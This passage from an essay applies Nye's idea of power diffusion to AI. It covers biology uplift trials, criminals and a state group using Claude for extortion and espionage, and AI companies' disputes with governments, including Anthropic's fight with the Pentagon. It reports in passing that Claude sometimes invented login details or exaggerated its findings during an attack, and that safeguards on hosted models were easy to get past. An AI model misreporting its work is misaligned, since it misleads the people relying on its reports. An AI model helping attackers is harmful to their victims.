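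The estimate is therefore based on what skilled people paid for materials years before ChatGPT existed. The comparison with a billion-dollar vaccine is uneven because the estimate covers only the extra cost of one project in a working laboratory, while the vaccine figure covers the whole cost of developing a medical product.

The figure still became associated with AI. After a 2024 meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, an American security forum that Nye's column also mentions, the columnist Nicholas Kristof discussed the horsepox experiment in the Deccan Herald and then turned directly to what AI might add. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison drew a more cautious lesson from the same meeting, writing that "no one knows how likely these risks are".

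### Criminals and spies

Hacking has come closest to Kreps's forecast. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped the criminal find weak points, break into networks, sort the stolen files and decide how much money to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

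This extortion case is better evidence for Nye's thesis than any of the biology trials, because threatening people to get money is a plain form of hard power. But Anthropic did not report how many victims paid, and nobody knows how far the criminal would have got without Claude.

Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing and used it against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people intervened at only a few decision points, although Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had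 published too little technical evidence for others to check its claims.

If Anthropic's estimate is right, and staff time limited the group, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. A lone criminal might get a similar multiple, but a spy agency starts with far more people. It also has intelligence about which targets are worth attacking, and its staff are protected from arrest at home. Access to the same tool can therefore leave the gap between them as wide as before, or wider.

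Cases from early 2026 show less skilled hackers working on a larger scale. Amazon reported in February that a Russian-speaking individual or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and moved on when a target was well defended. That month Gambit Security, an Israeli company, also reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, though some of those bodies denied a breach. AI seems to have let these attackers try many more targets, but there is less sign that it helped them breach well-defended ones, which fits Nye's old distinction between taking down a poorly defended website and breaking into a defence network.

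The record on disinformation is weaker. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that were using its models. Four came from Russia, China and Iran, and the fifth came from an Israeli company. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully enlarged the campaigns' audiences.

### Armed groups and drones

Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) cite these figures in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, along with reports that people linked to the cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones in combat. They conclude that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge."

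Kreps was right that armed groups would use many more drones, but the growth is poor evidence about AI. It is closer to Nye's original mechanism, in which a cheap consumer product gives a criminal organisation a capability that once belonged to air forces. Software that steers a drone or recognises its target would reduce the need for trained pilots, but the training in Ukraine suggests that skilled pilots are still worth considerable effort to obtain.

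Kempkey and colleagues think AI is more likely to help with planning. An attacker who wants advice normally has to trust another person, who may be an informer. An AI model can answer follow-up questions while its user works alone. They think this will probably lead to more attempts and more successes, but that the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack would limit how destructive it is.

### Journalists and campaigners

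Documented gains by benign groups are much harder to find. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the journalism network Connectas used AI-generated newsreaders to present reports from local outlets, so that no reporter had to appear on camera during a wave of arrests. This reduced the risk to reporters, a real achievement under a repressive government, but it did not change the government.

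In December 2023, the party of Pakistan's jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used an AI clone of his voice to deliver a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any rival party in the election two months later, but its opponents formed the government. Khan had a mass following long before the speech, so the seat count is little evidence of AI's effect on the election.

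Misuse is better documented than beneficial use partly because AI companies employ teams to investigate abuse and publish the striking cases, while a tenants' association that wins a dispute with a chatbot's help has no reason to announce it. The biology trials are also relevant to benign users. A patients' group trying to understand research on a rare disease needs much the same help with difficult written material that Zhang and colleagues measured, but it does not need to do laboratory work afterwards, such as growing a virus.

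### Cheap entry, anonymity and little to lose

In his table of actors, Nye credited individuals with low cost of entry, anonymity and little exposure to harm. AI has clearly lowered the cost of entry for hacking and computer-based research. In biology, the laboratory trial removed much of the financial barrier by giving every participant a workplace and materials, but more than nine in ten still failed. They mainly lacked skill, which takes time to acquire even with money. The most capable models may also be unavailable at any price, as when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026.

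Anonymity depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model can log conversations, spot suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Anthropic could describe the extortion campaign in detail because it had such records. But banning an account does not lead to its user's arrest by itself, and this ban came after the hacker had reached 17 victims. Someone who downloads an open-weight model leaves no such log and cannot be cut off, but has to use a model some months behind the best. Safeguards on hosted models are also unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

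People who run a downloaded model can hide only their conversations with it. A bioterrorist must still obtain materials, an extortionist must collect a payment, and a drone pilot has to be within range. Each of these steps gives the authorities a chance to notice, so AI protects anonymity best when the whole job happens on a computer.

AI has the least effect on how much an individual has to lose. A person who gets caught faces the same prison sentence with or without AI. AI may reduce the chance of getting caught by replacing accomplices, but government-backed hackers already had better protection. The biology trials provide no evidence about this advantage, because volunteers playing terrorists risk nothing and the trials could not measure how many real people would take the risk.

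### Harm, outcomes and missing cases

Unlike the trials, incident reports involve real attackers, but they have no comparison group, and companies choose which cases to publish. Publishing a dramatic case advertises a company's vigilance and the power of its product, while publishing one in which its safeguards failed badly may bring lawsuits. Developers also see much less of what happens outside their own services, so the reports probably miss attackers who use downloaded models. The number of published incidents therefore cannot show how common misuse is, or whether small groups gain more from AI than states do.

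Developers have a similar influence over the trials. Amazon staff co-wrote Gupta and colleagues' study, and Beam's developer reported its own test. The consultancy Nemesys Insights worked on both studies. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they leave few large studies by people with no stake in the results. The laboratory trial is the most useful of those few.

Power in Nye's sense is hard to find in either kind of evidence. GovAI estimates the possible harm from an epidemic in deaths and dollars, and RAND scored whether an attack plan would work, but neither assessed whether the attacker would then get what he wanted from anyone. A cult that wants mass death would succeed by causing it, but a group seeking a change of policy might kill thousands of people and only strengthen the government's resolve. A computer intrusion could directly serve the aims of the extortionist and the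 spies, since the stolen data was either what they wanted or a means of demanding it. Small actors are likely to gain power from AI first where causing harm leads that directly to what they want.

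## Case studies of AI companies and the governments they deal with

AI companies are non-state actors, so any power they gain from governments counts as diffusion in Nye's sense, even if only a few companies gain it. Suppose ten governments each hold 10% of all power, and two companies then take 40% of each government's share. Each company now has 20% of all power, and each government has 6%. Power has diffused because non-state actors went from holding none of it to holding 40%, but it has also become more concentrated because each company holds twice as much as any government did before.

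Nobody can measure power as precisely as in this example, but a case study of diffusion would still have to show that a company's rise left governments less able to get what they want. Growth alone is not enough, because a company can become enormous without taking power from any government.

### OpenAI's influence on norms

In *Power Diffusion as the Third Dimension of Complex Interdependence*, Todorović and Šljivančanin (2026) apply Nye's concept to OpenAI, which they compare with the state of California. They define diffusion as a process that spreads influence across several levels, so that states no longer have a monopoly on shaping outcomes. They analyse documents about each case to examine how influence works, but do not try to quantify it.

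The study finds that OpenAI has no legal authority but helps set norms for the whole industry. The company limits access to its models, releases new ones in stages after testing, and advised the European Union on its AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Its influence comes from its expertise and reputation, and also depends on partners such as Microsoft. The study also accepts that power may diffuse and concentrate at the same time.

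There is little evidence on whether OpenAI's rise has changed what governments can do, which matters most for Nye's thesis. Todorović and Šljivančanin show that OpenAI took part in European consultations, but not that this changed any rule, and they don't compare governments' power before and after the company's rise. The EU still passed a binding law that applies to OpenAI. Much of the material comes from OpenAI's own website, including an offer to help other countries build AI "on rails led by the United States". If that offer succeeds, it may extend American power as much as OpenAI's.

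California is the stronger of the two cases because its influence can be measured. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia, with about 40% of American vehicle sales, follow at least some of its emissions standards. But California is itself a government, and it can set those standards only because federal law grants it an exemption.

### Control of chips and computing power

In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) attributes the power of AI companies to their control of technical foundations that others need. He calls this private authority infrastructural power. Nvidia, for example, designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and its programming interface, CUDA, is the industry standard. Weymouth calls such companies "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what terms, with little government oversight.

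But much of his article describes governments regaining control. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, later extended the controls to other countries, and coordinated them with the Netherlands and Japan. Governments also form what he calls techno-blocs, which are alliances with selected companies and other states. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates obtained access to leading Nvidia chips by agreeing to adopt American security standards and offering money and cheap energy. The EU has few leading AI companies, so it uses access to its large market to make foreign companies follow its rules.

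The word "warlords" doesn't fit these arrangements well. Nvidia can set terms for its customers, but the US government decides which countries it may sell to. Weymouth accepts that states can contain or co-opt the companies, though he thinks they can't fully control them. The clearest losers are countries that have no chips and nothing to trade for them, and the power they lose goes partly to companies and partly to stronger states.

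Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, gives figures for computing power and research funding that can be read alongside Weymouth's figures for chips.

| Input | Who holds it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia supplies 92% | Weymouth |
| Output of contract chip factories | Taiwan's TSMC produces 65% | Weymouth |
| Performance of AI computing clusters, May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% | Segal |
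| American money for AI | Private investment over $109 billion (2024); federal non-defence research about $3.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | Segal |

A newer comparison also shows a large American lead in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Segal's figures put China at a fifth of the American total. The lower 7% figure does not mean that China has since fallen further behind, because Epoch AI compared two sites and Segal compared two countries.

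Segal's national shares also count machines by location rather than owner, so Colossus 2 adds to the American share even though it belongs to a company. Private investment was about 33 times federal research spending, although the two figures cover different years, investment includes much besides research, and the federal figure leaves out defence. The gap has probably grown since. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about three times Segal's federal figure for a whole year.

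The American government therefore depends on companies for a technology it mostly did not pay for. Segal contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries. The government's reliance gives the companies bargaining power, but how much they gain from it depends on what the government can do in return.

### Starlink and Bremmer's change of mind

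In 2021 Ian Bremmer described a "technopolar" world in which a few technology companies rivalled states, and considered futures in which either the companies or the governments prevailed. By 2025 he thought he had framed the contest wrongly. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he argues that corporate and state power are fusing, with companies shaping public policy in the United States and serving the ruling party in China.

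Bremmer's main example of private power is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia invaded in 2022, which helped keep the country online. When Ukraine later asked for coverage around Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with underwater drones, Musk refused because he feared escalation. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

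Starlink is among the clearest cases of power in Nye's sense, though it isn't an AI system. Musk wanted to keep his network out of the attack, two governments wanted otherwise, and he got his way. Bremmer goes too far in saying that Musk "single-handedly altered the trajectory of a war", since nobody knows what the attack would have achieved.

Bremmer's example of the fusion of the two kinds of power is the nearly $300 million that Musk spent helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election and the authority over federal agencies that followed. But Musk left government at the end of May 2025 and soon quarrelled with Trump in public, so the arrangement was less stable than "fusion" suggests. The commercial ties have lasted longer. Drawing on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between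 the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI, although one of the four companies was fighting the Pentagon in court by the time the records were published.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter a model or shut it down once the military had it.

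In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

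Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the government-wide ban while the case continued, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

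On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, who had issued the March order in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of that case. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. The law at issue concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

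The Pentagon continued to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says the designation still applies to the department and the defence industry. The designation under the second law was still in force. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to move the rest within weeks.

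On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

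The two decisions concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges also disagree about what makes a supplier dangerous. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage its product. The appeals majority thought it enough that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in a military operation. The government's concern is reasonable, because an army should hesitate to depend on a supplier that disputes what the product is for. But the government could have dealt with that problem by dropping the contract. It had also conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic stood out because it refused and criticized the government publicly, so other companies have reason to fear the same treatment if they refuse.

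On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who got the outcome they wanted

Most of the moves in the dispute correspond to a resource in Nye's table of actors.

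| Move | Resource in Nye's table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps two limits on use | An organisation's control of its product | The limits survived, but the military work went elsewhere |
| Anthropic argues its case in public | Brand and reputation | Lin protected the criticism; the Pentagon cited it as a reason for distrust |
| Hegseth threatens compulsion and applies the risk label | A government's legal coercion within its borders | Anthropic did not give way, and the courts split |
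| Trump bars agencies, and Hegseth bars contractors | Control of access to a large market | Lin blocked both orders |
| The Pentagon turns to other suppliers | Government budgets | The Pentagon obtained AI on its own terms |
| Anthropic sues | None | It won one case and lost the other, pending a possible rehearing |

In the table, Nye lists legal action only as a weakness of organisations, but in these lawsuits a company used it against a government. It could do so because a government is made up of separate actors, and a judge can overrule a defence secretary. This makes the American state less able to coerce a company than its laws and budget suggest.

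Neither side got everything it wanted, but on balance the Pentagon did better. It failed to obtain Claude without limits, but its larger aim was to have capable AI that no company could restrict. OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic kept its own model out of two uses it opposed, but it could not stop the military from pursuing those uses with other companies' models. It also told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Google's refusal to censor its Chinese search results in 2010 had likewise left the market to Baidu.

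Musk's position in Ukraine was stronger than Anthropic's for two reasons. He still controlled the satellites after Ukraine began using them, whereas Anthropic had handed over a model it could not monitor or switch off. Ukraine also had no comparable network available at short notice, while the Pentagon had several AI companies competing for its business. Infrastructural power seems to depend on both conditions, and a large market share does not guarantee either.

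### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic had more leverage when it had something its rivals lacked. On 7 April 2026, the day before the appeals court first ruled against it, the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May government lawyers defended the risk label in court while the administration was working out how to adopt Mythos.

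The technical lead behind this leverage was real but fairly short. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, with a less certain gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Selected organisations therefore had about two months to repair their systems before everyone else got comparable ability. Giving them this head start was sensible, but a private company decided which organisations received it.

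Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company can also still use an internal model for its own research, which could widen its lead over everyone outside.

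In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for controls on access that go well beyond a single release. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival states have worked together to keep from terrorists. They propose that governments track advanced chips, companies guard the weights of their best models against theft, and safeguards in the models block dangerous requests.

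Each of these controls gives power to whoever runs it. An authority that tracks chips to keep them from terrorists can also deny them to a political opponent or a small country. A company that guards its model weights from thieves also keeps them from competitors, and a company that screens biology questions decides which patients' groups count as legitimate. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation. The controls may still be worth having, especially where a single attacker could cause an epidemic, but they limit dangerous small groups by giving more power to a few companies and governments.

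The strategy also includes a check on the strongest players, though only between states. It predicts that a country that tries to dominate through AI will face sabotage by its rivals. That threat would do little to protect citizens if their own government, or their country's largest AI company, used the controls against them.

### Law and competition as checks

Defenders of restricted access can reply that law and competition limit what a gatekeeper can do. The Anthropic case gives this reply some support. Lin blocked the government-wide ban within a month, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their rival. Competition also limits companies, because the leading developers' models are close in quality. If one developer turned a customer away, the customer could usually find a comparable model elsewhere.

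Competition can weaken a company's restrictions whether they are selfish or responsible. It would protect a small country from a company that tried to overcharge it, but it also let the Pentagon escape two limits, one meant to protect citizens from surveillance and the other to protect people in war zones from unreliable weapons. If a company loses customers because of its safeguards against bioterrorism, competition will put pressure on those safeguards too. A rule that binds every developer would remove that pressure, but it would give more control to whoever writes it.

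Courts have limits too. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not bring back the military's business, and the appeals court in Washington deferred to the Pentagon on national security. The law is even weaker across borders. Weymouth points out that international trade and tax institutions exist to discipline states, and restraining AI companies would require new powers, including competition rules that apply across countries.

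Both checks also depend on at least one developer disagreeing with the government. The dispute over Anthropic's limits reached a court because the company refused to drop them and could afford to sue. If every leading developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms in private, no company would have had a reason to sue, and customers who disliked the terms would have had no rival to turn to.
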